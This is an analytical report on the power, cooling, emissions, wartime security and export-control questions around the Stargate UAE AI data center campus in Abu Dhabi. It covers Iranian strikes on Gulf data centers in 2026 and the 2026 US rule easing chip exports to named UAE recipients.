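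PwC's *The new energy dynamic part 2* puts the computing load of all data centers in the Middle East at about 1.2 gigawatts in 2025, slightly more than that of Stargate UAE alone. Abu Dhabi has one industrial customer on this scale, Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA). According to The National (2025), EGA has contracted for 23 terawatt-hours a year for 24 years, which will make it the largest single customer on the emirate's grid. Stargate UAE at full load would use 38% as much electricity as EGA, and the full campus would use nearly twice as much as EGA.

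Five days after the partners announced Stargate UAE, the country's energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, called the demand for electricity "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", with data centers needing ever more of it (Argus Media, *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars*, 2025).

### What the forecasts leave room for

The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), a state company, buys all of Abu Dhabi's electricity and plans its power plants. In its capacity statement for 2024 to 2037, which predates the campus, EWEC assumed that demand would grow by around 5% a year, according to Zawya's *EWEC forecasts nearly emissions-free water production by 2031*. By September 2026, it was forecasting a 70% rise in demand between 2026 and 2033, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi expects 45% emissions cut as electricity demand rises* (2026). Growth of 5% a year would raise demand by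 only 41% over those seven years. Data centers are an obvious reason for the steeper forecast, although the aluminium contract may also explain some of it.

The new forecast is large enough to include the campus. Even if EWEC supplied only half of the country's electricity, a 70% increase would be about 60 terawatt-hours. But that increase also has to cover new homes, factories and air conditioning.

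In March 2026, Wood Mackenzie forecast that electricity use by the UAE's data centers would rise from about 3 terawatt-hours a year to just over 6 by 2030. At full load, the first phase of Stargate UAE and a 200-megawatt expansion that Khazna is delivering for Microsoft would together use 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, more than the entire forecast increase. Either Wood Mackenzie doubts that the rest of Stargate UAE will be running by 2030, or it left the project out.

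The demand forecast from Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy also looks outdated. Abdulaziz Alobaidli, the department's head of regulation, expected demand to double by 2050 in The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). If EWEC is right about the next seven years, a doubling by 2050 would leave growth of only 18% over the following 17 years.

### Nuclear power

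Barakah's four reactors have all been in commercial operation since September 2024. They supply around a quarter of the UAE's electricity, according to Gulf News' *Nation’s reactors drive net-zero push and set benchmark for nuclear transparency*. The plant already runs steadily and existing customers use its output, so connecting a data center to the grid would not make it generate more. If the campus took Barakah's power, other plants would have to supply those customers instead.

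Companies already compete to claim this power as their own. EWEC sells it through the national grid, where nobody can tell one plant's electricity from another's. Abu Dhabi therefore issues Clean Energy Certificates, which let buyers claim a set amount of clean generation. Barakah backs 85% of them, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant completes first year of full fleet operations*, and the buyers include EGA, the oil company ADNOC and the steelmaker EMSTEEL. G42 could also buy certificates and call the campus nuclear-powered, but that alone would not add any generating capacity.

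A second set of reactors at the Barakah nuclear plant could supply later parts of the campus in the late 2030s. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) reported recent signs that Abu Dhabi might start buying the reactors a year or two later than expected, depending on demand and cost. Large reactors take many years to build, so these are very unlikely to help Stargate UAE open on time.

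### Solar power and batteries

The UAE had 6.8 gigawatts of renewable capacity at the end of 2024, according to Rahman (2025), in *UAE’s clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*. Solar panels rarely produce their rated output and produce nothing at night, so that capacity is far less useful to a data center than 6.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity would be.

EWEC and the state renewables developer Masdar are building a plant that is meant to solve this problem by combining panels with batteries. Masdar lists 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of storage, which together should deliver a constant 1 gigawatt. The sizes make sense:

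- A constant gigawatt is 24 gigawatt-hours a day.
- To produce that, 5.2 gigawatts of panels need the equivalent of 4.6 hours a day at full output, plus something extra for losses in the batteries.
- Full batteries can supply a gigawatt for 19 hours, leaving five hours in the middle of the day for the panels to supply it directly while they recharge the batteries.

However, the plant is meant to provide the gigawatt round the clock only between April and October, according to MEED Projects' *EWEC/Masdar* (2025). Winter days are shorter and the sun is lower, so the panels probably cannot fill the batteries reliably. This timing suits the grid because air conditioning raises demand in summer, and gas plants sit idle in winter when demand falls. But a data center needs roughly the same power in January as in July, so gas would have to supply part of it for the other five months.

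Masdar began construction in October 2025, finalized the project's funding in June 2026, and expects to finish in 2027. The project costs about $6 billion, compared with $38 billion for a gigawatt data center and its computers, according to Epoch AI's model. The cost of power is therefore unlikely to stop the campus, but finding the time and equipment to build enough of it is harder.

Including cooling and losses, the full campus would need six or seven such plants, with 31 to 36 gigawatts of panels and 114 to 133 gigawatt-hours of batteries. They would cost $36 billion to $42 billion. EWEC is aiming for 35 gigawatts of solar in all of Abu Dhabi by 2035, according to The National's *EWEC targets 45 per cent cut in carbon emissions* (2026). Running the campus on solar power around the clock would take nearly all of that capacity.

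The 2030 target has grown from about 7.5 gigawatts in the capacity statement to 20.1 gigawatts in MEED's *Ewec prepares EoIs for two solar PV projects* (2026). In November 2025, EWEC was still forecasting a little over 18 gigawatts for 2035. It has yet to find developers for much of the planned capacity.

Other customers also have claims on the solar power. EGA's contract promises it a rising share of renewable and clean electricity as EWEC's solar projects open, according to Saudi Gulf Projects' *EGA, TAQA, DUBAL Holding and EWEC sign agreements to decarbonise aluminium production* (2025). The state utility TAQA has said the solar and battery plant will supply "AI data centres", without naming the campus.

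Much of the plant's equipment is Chinese. ESG News' *Masdar, EWEC Break Ground on $6B Solar Storage Project* lists CATL as the battery supplier and Jinko and JA Solar as the panel suppliers. AAP's *Sungrow and Masdar Sign 7.5GWh Energy Storage System* (2026) reports that Sungrow, another Chinese company, won a contract in May 2026 for 7.5 gigawatt-hours of storage. G42 has removed Chinese hardware from its data centers to satisfy the US government, but its American chips will probably run partly on electricity from Chinese panels and batteries.

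### Gas plants and grid links

Gas provides about 71% of the UAE's electricity, according to the most recent International Energy Agency data that Chambers cites. The gas comes from ADNOC's wells and by pipeline from Qatar.

The gas plant most closely tied to AI is Al Dhafra, a 1-gigawatt plant that TAQA is building to supply data centers. TAQA will own it outright and sell the power to EWEC for 24 years. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing* puts the cost at 3.6 billion dirhams (about $1 billion), with banks lending roughly 85% of it. Construction had started when TAQA closed the financing in December 2025.

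Al Dhafra is an open-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine and lets the hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas, but it costs more and takes longer to build. Open-cycle plants are best for filling gaps in supply. An industry source quoted in MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) said Al Dhafra was meant as backup for the solar and battery plant. The two plants together are therefore better thought of as one dependable gigawatt, with some extra in summer, than as two separate gigawatts.

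Two larger combined-cycle plants are planned:

- Taweelah C, with 2.5 gigawatts. In April 2025, MEED expected EWEC to award the contract that year, but Chambers' 2026 guide still says only that EWEC "may be planning" it.
- Al Nouf, with up to 3.3 gigawatts. EWEC asked for proposals in August 2025, and MEES, an energy newsletter, gives a start date of the third quarter of 2029. It says the plant would help to meet demand from AI data centers.

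Al Nouf was planned to serve more than the campus. Before the campus project, EWEC already wanted 5.1 gigawatts of new gas plants by 2028 to cover peak demand and support its solar farms.

The solar and battery plant, Al Dhafra and new power lines form a single 36 billion dirham ($9.8 billion) programme, which EWEC and TAQA confirmed in April 2025, a month before Trump unveiled the campus. About $2.45 billion of the money is for the grid, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi balances AI and net zero with $9.8bn infra spend*. TAQA's transmission company will build links from the new plants to "new sources of energy demand". These surely include the campus, but it is unclear how much capacity the lines there will have.

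According to Chambers, a data center in Abu Dhabi can buy power from the grid, which has a special tariff for cloud computing, or get a licence to generate its own on site. The campus will probably buy from the grid, since the new plants will sell to EWEC. This would make its supply more secure, because a fault at one plant would not shut the campus down, but it would have to compete with other customers for power on the hottest days.

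Abu Dhabi plans to spend far more on the wider system. *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* (Warner, 2026) gives a figure of almost $82 billion over the next decade. Alobaidli gave a similar amount, more than 300 billion dirhams, but spread it over "the coming decades" and included generation as well as the grid. The difference matters for supplying 5 gigawatts by the early 2030s, because spreading the spending over a longer period could leave less of it available by then.

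### Cooling in desert heat

Computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a gigawatt of computers needs equipment that can remove a gigawatt of heat. In GB300 racks, liquid carries most of it away from the chips. The operator then has to get the heat out of the building, and can do so in two main ways:

- Dry systems blow outdoor air over pipes or coils. They use almost no water, but when the air is hotter than 40°C they often need chillers, which are essentially large refrigerators and use a lot of electricity.
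- Evaporative systems let some water evaporate, which removes heat with less electricity. They consume water continuously and work less well in humid air, which is common on the Gulf coast in summer.

The partners' announcements did not specify which the campus would use.

IT Business Net assumes that total power is 1.18 times IT power, which it calls typical of new desert data centers in the UAE. At that ratio, cooling and losses for the full Stargate UAE cluster would take 180 megawatts, almost as much as all the computers in the first phase. At the highest ratio in Epoch AI's range, they would take 400 megawatts. The press release gives no source for its ratio. Designers often quote a yearly average, but chillers work hardest on August afternoons, when air conditioners elsewhere are also pushing the grid towards its peak.

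The companies have not published a figure for water, but physics gives a rough one. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules. If Stargate UAE ran at full load and removed all its heat by evaporation:

- 3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour
- 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours × 1.5 litres ≈ 13 million cubic metres a year
- 13 million ÷ 365 ≈ 36,000 cubic metres a day

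The real amount would be somewhat higher, because operators also need water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. By 2031, EWEC plans to have enough reverse osmosis plants, which push seawater through a membrane to remove the salt, to be able to produce more than 3.5 million cubic metres of water a day. Stargate UAE would need about 1% of that and the full campus 5%. Desalinating the water would add only about half a percent to the cluster's electricity use. Water is therefore a much smaller problem than power, and evaporating water to save electricity could make sense even in a desert.

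### Would the mix "minimize carbon emissions"?

In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the finished campus would use nuclear, solar and gas power "to minimize carbon emissions". It did not say how much of each.

If the campus buys from the grid, one way to estimate its emissions is to use the grid's average emissions per megawatt-hour. Alobaidli puts the clean share of Abu Dhabi's electricity at 45% and expects 60% within five years. In its capacity statement, EWEC forecast an average of 190 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour by 2030, down from 330 in 2019. At the 2030 rate, Stargate UAE would cause about 1.7 million tonnes a year at full load, and the whole campus 8.3 million.

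The grid average understates the campus's emissions because new demand does not draw equally on every plant. On a summer night, Barakah is already running and solar panels produce nothing, so extra demand falls on batteries and gas. Official figures for Barakah indicate how much that gas can emit. The plant avoids 22.4 million tonnes of emissions a year by generating about 40 terawatt-hours, or 560 kilograms for every megawatt-hour it replaces. At that rate, Stargate UAE would cause 4.9 million tonnes a year and the whole campus 24.5 million. An efficient new combined-cycle gas plant would emit much less, roughly 350 kilograms per megawatt-hour.

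The capacity statement projected that EWEC's total emissions would fall from 42 million tonnes in 2019 to about 22 million by the mid-2030s. A 5-gigawatt campus running on gas could nearly double the mid-2030s figure, or more than double it, depending on the type of plant. EWEC now forecasts a 45% drop by 2035, according to TradeArabia's *EWEC forecasts 45pc drop in power, water emissions by 2035* (2026), compared with around 50% previously. If both forecasts use 2019 as the baseline, expected emissions have risen by about 2 million tonnes, even though EWEC has nearly doubled its solar forecast. Faster growth in demand is the most likely explanation.

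The solar and battery plant is the strongest support for the official claim. Its backers expect it to avoid 5.7 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, more than a gigawatt of computers running on gas would produce. But the plant offsets the campus's emissions only if Abu Dhabi would not have built it anyway. Otherwise, the same solar power could have replaced gas that existing customers now use. Abu Dhabi announced the plant as part of its AI plans, so some of the avoided emissions can be attributed to the campus. The campus is also partly responsible for the emissions from Al Dhafra.

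The campus will be cleaner than one that runs on gas alone, and the first gigawatt could be much cleaner if Masdar's plant works as planned. But "minimize" is too strong a word for this mix, because nobody has announced enough clean power for the other 4 gigawatts to justify it.

### How far power limits the plan

The first 200 megawatts should not strain Abu Dhabi's power plants. Including cooling, this phase needs about 1% of the emirate's 25 gigawatts of installed capacity. Alobaidli says the Iran war neither damaged the system nor interrupted supply. If this phase is late, the cause is more likely to be the chips, the construction or a local grid connection than a shortage of generation.

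Powering the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE is feasible if the AI power programme stays on schedule. Masdar's plant is due in 2027, before Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028 for the complete cluster, and Al Dhafra can generate power when there isn't enough sun. There is little spare capacity, because the cluster needs more than a gigawatt once cooling is included, and the two plants are also meant to serve other data centers. EWEC would have to supply the shortfall from the rest of the grid, which is easy in winter but harder in August.

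At 5 gigawatts, power becomes a serious limit. The campus would need 6 to 7 gigawatts with cooling, while Al Dhafra, Masdar's plant and Al Nouf together would provide at most 5.3. Al Nouf is not due until 2029. Abu Dhabi would have to reserve all three plants for the campus and build more, while also supplying a growing population and economy. The full campus looks plausible in the early 2030s at the earliest, and only if EWEC orders several more plants soon.

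S&P Global Commodity Insights' *US National Power Demand Study* (2025) attributes delays for American developers to outdated grid-connection procedures, local opposition, slow permits, trouble building power lines and equipment shortages. Abu Dhabi can avoid most of these problems because state companies plan, build and buy the power, and the ruling family wants the project. TAQA closed the financing for Al Dhafra about eight months after confirming the project. Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, told MEED that other markets would find it hard to copy the UAE's use of state-owned assets and purchase agreements.

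State control helps less with equipment, since Abu Dhabi has to buy turbines and transformers from the same manufacturers as everyone else. Its advantage is largest for a site of several gigawatts, which an American developer might spend years trying to get approved. The UAE will now probably spread the campus over several sites, which could make it easier to connect to the grid but would require just as many power plants.

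## The Iran war and the redesign, February to September 2026

The war with Iran led to the idea of splitting up the campus. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began airstrikes that killed Iran's supreme leader and many other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states that host American forces, and it aimed more of them at the UAE than at any other country. By 10 May, the UAE had reported shooting down 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones.

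### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Drones hit data centers in the UAE on the second day of the war. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at first reported only that "objects" had struck one of its sites, "creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media. About 60 AWS services went down in the region. On 3 March, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS had since acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure. The outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026).

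Cloud companies plan for accidents by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back each other up. This works well against a local fire or power cut, which usually affects only one zone. AWS had three zones in the UAE, and two were offline for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once.

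The disruption lasted much longer than a day. Tom's Hardware reported another drone attack on AWS in Bahrain a few weeks after the first, and a further strike in early April. On 30 April, Amazon said it would take several months to restore its operations in both countries, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Amazon had suspended billing in the meantime.

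Iran attacked Bahrain again in July. On 21 July, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). European satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites, though "destroyed" may have been an exaggeration. The conflict monitor ACLED dated strikes on data centers that Amazon owned or used to 18, 21, 22 and 24 July, according to the Chinese finance portal CFi's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026).

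On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in one of its UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) names the zone, which AWS had reported on fire on 1 March. The whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline. The damage there covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

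These attacks are the best available evidence on whether spreading out data centers protects them. It helped in the UAE, where customers who kept copies in another zone did not permanently lose their data, but it was not enough in Bahrain, which Iran attacked repeatedly.

### The threat against Stargate UAE

Around the end of March, the IRGC named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". The list included G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), so it covered at least four of the six partners in Stargate UAE. That same month, CSIS counted 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE as Iranian targets, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

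On 2 April, Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. The city's media office called the claim "fake news", but a day later it confirmed that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building. Nobody was hurt.

On 3 April, Iran released a video about the campus. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, the spokesman for Iran's joint military command, said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants, Iran would attack Israel's power plants, energy sites and communications technology, along with similar companies in the region that had American shareholders. He said they would all face "complete and utter annihilation". The video then showed a satellite image of the Stargate UAE construction site, captioned with the boast that nothing stays hidden from Iran's sight.

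The spoken threat covered a large group of targets, but the pictures singled out the campus. The Next Web reported that Iran had threatened the facility "by name". The threat was conditional and meant to deter Trump, who had been threatening to bomb Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the ocean. Trump agreed to a ceasefire within days.

An attack in April would have done less damage than one today. G42 did not receive the first chips under its own licence until May, so the site was still mostly unfinished buildings. By Epoch AI's estimates, filling the halls with $5.2 billion of computers roughly triples the value of what Iran could destroy.

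The video also raised the question of the campus's location, which its builders had not made public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. Its air defences may help protect the campus, but a missile that misses the base, or debris from one that is shot down, could hit a data hall.

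### The war since the ceasefire

The April ceasefire broke down in July, and the United States and Iran have fought at a lower intensity since then. In late June they had also promised to stop attacking each other, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*, but that promise did not last either.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins, with Pakistan as mediator |
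| 21 April | Trump extends it indefinitely |
| 17 June | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum that allows 60 days to negotiate a final deal |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after attacks by both sides |
| 18–24 July | Iran strikes data centers in Bahrain |
| 18 August | The UAE reports that Iran has fired two missiles towards it |
| Early September | The United States and Iran exchange another round of strikes |

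As of 4 December there was no final deal. Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were not negotiable (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. Gulf states were also still in danger. In late November, Iran was accused of a deadly drone attack in Kuwait (CBS News, *Iran accused of deadly drone attack in Kuwait*).

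If the first phase of Stargate UAE opens this winter, it will be within range of a hostile army, with no peace agreement in place. Even with an agreement, the builders would have to consider the risk of attack, because data center buildings last for decades.

### What Reuters reported on 11 September

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks, so the review probably started before Iran's video. Reuters published the first account of the review on 11 September. The agency's six anonymous sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives with knowledge of the discussions. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of a single campus.

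The sources also described several kinds of protection, some with more support than others:

| Measure | Sources | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading later data centers over several sites | Four | One attack cannot disable everything |
| Building some facilities underground | Four | Protects the computers from a direct hit |
| Interceptors and electronic jamming | Three | Stops drones and missiles before they arrive |
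| Facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's | Two | The strongest protection, for a small part of the project |
| Blast-resistant concrete | One | Limits damage from debris and near misses |
| Backup power and cooling | One | Keeps the site running after damage outside the halls |

An industry executive and one other person said the first phase would continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attacks. They expected only the rest of the campus to be spread out.

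It matters to OpenAI whether they meant the full gigawatt, as Reuters does, or only the 200 megawatts under construction. If they meant the full gigawatt, OpenAI's cluster stays together and the change affects the other 4 gigawatts. If they meant only the 200 megawatts, the remaining 800 megawatts planned for OpenAI could also end up elsewhere.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. It neither confirmed nor denied the redesign. OpenAI cited "good progress" and did not address the redesign. SoftBank declined to comment, and Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond.

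Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Its article also doesn't say how many sites there would be.

Other outlets repeated the story but left out some of this uncertainty. The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, presents the split as a fact, although the article itself is more tentative. The $30 billion is also the cost of Stargate UAE, the part of the campus that may stay where it is. The figure goes back at least to January 2026, when the UAE's AI minister put the cost of a gigawatt at more than $30 billion, according to The Next Web. That was before the war, so his estimate cannot include the new protection.

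Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that changes to harden critical infrastructure were "vitally necessary". He called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

### How much air defences can do

Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, described commercial data centers as "large, relatively fragile" and without air defences of their own, in an article that Small Wars Journal quotes. The UAE's early results show how much national air defences could do for such buildings. By 2 March, the defence ministry had detected 689 drones and shot down 645. If every drone had the same chance of getting through, and Iran sent ten at one building, the odds would be:

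- 44 ÷ 689 ≈ 6.4% for each drone
- 1 − 0.936¹⁰ ≈ 48% for at least one of the ten

This is only a rough guide, because defenders may ignore a drone heading for empty desert, and a site with its own interceptors should do better than the national average. Jamming can also throw off drones that rely on satellite navigation or a radio link, though it is less effective against ballistic missiles. There is interest in stronger concrete because no defence is likely to stop everything, and debris from an interception can still hit a building, as it did Oracle's in Dubai.

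### One site or many

Whether OpenAI and other customers would object to a network of smaller sites depends on how much they use the chips for training, which is harder to spread across sites than inference.

In a typical training run, groups of chips work through different batches of data and calculate how the model's numbers should change. They then have to combine their results before starting the next step. If the connection between them is slow, expensive chips sit idle. Suppose the model has a trillion of these numbers and two sites have to send each other a 2-byte correction for each one:

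- 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits
- 16 seconds on a link that carries 1 terabit a second
- 0.4 seconds on a link that carries 40

Inside a data center this is much easier, because each GB300 chip has its own network connection of 0.8 terabits a second and a 100-megawatt building would hold about 50,000 chips. Engineers can reduce the traffic between sites by compressing the corrections or combining them less often, but either method complicates the training and may make it less efficient.

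Distance is a smaller problem, because a signal can cross the UAE in a few milliseconds. The builders would mostly need to lay enough fibre.

Inference is easy to divide among sites. The chips in one GB300 rack together have about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model with several trillion parameters. Each copy of the model can answer its own users without exchanging data with copies elsewhere. If one site goes down, the operator can send its users to another that has spare capacity. OpenAI has promoted Stargate UAE as a place to serve users across the region, so it could probably accept a network of sites for that purpose.

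A few large sites would be enough even for training. If the UAE divided 4 gigawatts equally among eight sites, each 500-megawatt site would have room for 250,000 GB300 chips, two and a half times as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE. If it built forty 100-megawatt sites instead, the largest training runs would have to span several of them.

### What dispersal would protect, and what it would cost

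A single drone could not destroy a 5-gigawatt campus, which at 100 megawatts per building would have about 50 buildings spread over several square miles. But because they are on one site, the buildings would share a main power connection, water supply and access roads. An attacker who cut the power lines could shut down all 50.

Separate sites avoid that problem, but they lose some economies of scale. A site with ten chillers might keep one spare, which adds 10% to its cooling equipment. Five sites with two chillers each would need five spares, which adds 50%. The same applies to transformers, generators, guards and maintenance crews. Short-range interceptors protect only the area around them, so each site would also need its own set.

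American officials would also have more work, because G42 would have to reproduce its security controls at every site and inspectors would have to count chips in more places.

The full campus needs 6 to 7 gigawatts, and delivering that to one place would require several high-voltage lines and very large substations. Smaller sites could connect to the grid at different points, some closer to power plants, but all of them would still depend on the same gas. During the war, Iranian attacks damaged the Habshan gas facilities in Abu Dhabi and forced them to close temporarily. A long interruption there could affect every site at once.

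Spreading the campus across several sites would probably delay some of the later phases, because each new site needs land, ground surveys and a grid connection. Once the sites are ready, crews could work on several in parallel. But even a single 100-megawatt site can run late. Khazna's project in Ajman slipped by more than a year.

The delay to the first phase depends on which protection the builders choose. They can put interceptors and jammers outside the halls without stopping other work. Stronger walls or extra cooling pipes are harder to add to buildings that are nearly complete.

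### Putting data centers underground

Operators in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. The UAE's terrain is less suitable because it is mostly flat desert, with mountains in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Outside the mountains, builders would probably dig a pit, build the hall inside it and cover the roof.

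Modern AI computers pack a lot of computing into little space, which makes them easier to put underground. A GB300 rack draws 140 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 700 of them. If each rack and its share of the aisles takes 3 square metres, they would fit into about 2,100 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. The transformers, batteries and cooling machinery take up far more room. A builder could therefore bury the racks, which make up most of the value, and leave much of the other equipment on the surface.

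Cooling is the main difficulty, because the operator has to bring the computers' heat up to the open air. If water carries it and warms by 10°C on the way, a 100-megawatt hall needs about 2.4 cubic metres of water every second:

- 100,000 kilowatts ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2,400 kilograms of water a second

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. The water can circulate in a closed loop, so the site does not consume it, but the pumps have to run constantly. The chillers or cooling towers at the other end of the loop need outdoor air, which leaves them exposed to attack.

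A drone that hit the chillers would force the computers to shut down, but the chips would survive. Servers and networking for 100 megawatts cost about $2.6 billion in Epoch AI's model, so losing them would be much worse than replacing some chillers. Backup cooling belongs in the same plan as underground halls because a hit on the chillers would still stop the computers.

Nobody has published a cost for burying any part of the project, but Epoch AI's model can be used for an estimate. In that model, buildings, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt. If going underground doubled that, the total cost of a gigawatt would rise by about a third, to $50 billion, and 4 gigawatts would cost an extra $48 billion. Strengthening surface buildings would be far cheaper. If it added 20% to the $12 billion, the total would rise by about 6%.

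Excavation would also delay the installation of racks, because tunnelling into rock is slower than pouring a slab on sand. For these reasons, the UAE is unlikely to bury most of the project. Reuters' sources mentioned mountains only for the most sensitive data, so ordinary chatbot traffic would probably stay on the surface or in shallower halls.

Moving military data and work elsewhere would also weaken one possible justification for an Iranian attack on OpenAI's cluster. Iran said it was targeting Amazon in Bahrain because the company supported the US military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026). The cluster would still be at risk, since the April video threatened companies merely for having American shareholders.

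### Insurers and investors

The evidence on insurance is thin. In April, The Next Web wrote that insurers and lenders were reassessing the risks of building in the region, without naming any. It also quoted an analyst who had asked Reuters "who's going to insure a $20bn facility in the Middle East" if a $5,000 drone could take it out.

The analyst's comparison exaggerates what one cheap drone can do to a large site, but the concern is reasonable. A 100-megawatt building with its computers would cost about $3.8 billion, and Amazon's experience shows that a strike can do permanent damage. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owners would have to buy special cover or bear the risk themselves.

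No insurance premium for the campus has been published. Insuring the $7.6 billion first phase at 1% of its value would cost $76 million a year. That is small compared with the value the computers would lose, which is about $1 billion a year if they last five years. At 10%, the premium would be $760 million a year and could change whether the project makes sense. G42 may not need a commercial insurer, because the Emirati state could promise to cover the losses, though an American company that owned chips there would want that promise in writing.

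An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors who works with data center operators said that the war had not deterred local investors, according to a Bloomberg article that the Saudi business daily Al Eqtisadiah published as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Foreign investors were more divided, with some continuing almost as before and others preferring to wait. A large private equity group was looking for data centers to buy in the Gulf because it expected demand to keep growing.

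Khazna said it had not seen any slowdown in customers' demand or confidence. It has an interest in saying so, but the state-backed companies kept building the campus through the war, after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting. American companies have not abandoned the region either. Despite its losses in Bahrain and the UAE, Amazon recently announced up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, though that is only 1% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity.

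Abu Dhabi has enough money to continue without its more cautious foreign backers. MGX raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI investment funds ever. Customers may be harder to replace. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that the big cloud companies would probably redistribute their data centers to reduce their risk. He said Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clarity about American rules, the largest projects could end up as expensive real estate without servers. Washington eased its rules for G42 in July, partly in return for the UAE's support in the war, but it cannot make American companies sign leases there.

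## The export rule of July 2026 and the ownership of G42

On 10 July 2026, BIS began letting G42, OpenAI, Oracle and a short list of others bring advanced AI chips into the UAE without a licence. G42's permission runs out on 6 April 2027, and its executives have since discussed selling a majority of the company to Americans so that it can keep buying chips.

In the Federal Register, BIS gave several reasons for the change, including the UAE's role in the Iran war, its status since September 2024 as a "Major Defense Partner", and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had approached the White House after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

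### What BIS changed

BIS made three changes:

1. It took the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. Membership had blocked many licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without applying each time. For example, an exporter could not use one to show a missile-controlled drone at a trade fair in the UAE.
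2. It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members include South Korea, Japan and many European countries. Exporters to these countries can use a broad exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military goods, satellites and industrial equipment. In the UAE, only recipients that BIS has approved by name can benefit from it.
3. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, but exempted a list of named recipients.

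The top AI chips formally needed a licence to go anywhere in the world, but BIS enforced this only for a few country groups, including D:4, and for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Removing the UAE from D:4 would by itself have ended enforcement for most buyers there, so BIS wrote that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE, except for the recipients on the list.

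Much of the press wrongly reported that chips had become licence-free for the whole UAE. Squire Patton Boggs corrected those reports in July, pointing out that BIS has to approve recipients by name. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* likewise warned that the headlines suggested broader access than some companies would get. An Emirati start-up that wants a rack of GB300s still needs a licence, as it did in June.

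The change is large for the companies on the list, though. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) distinguishes between the two benefits BIS granted. Approved recipients can get AI chips without a licence or a licence exception, while goods under STA still have to meet that exception's conditions.

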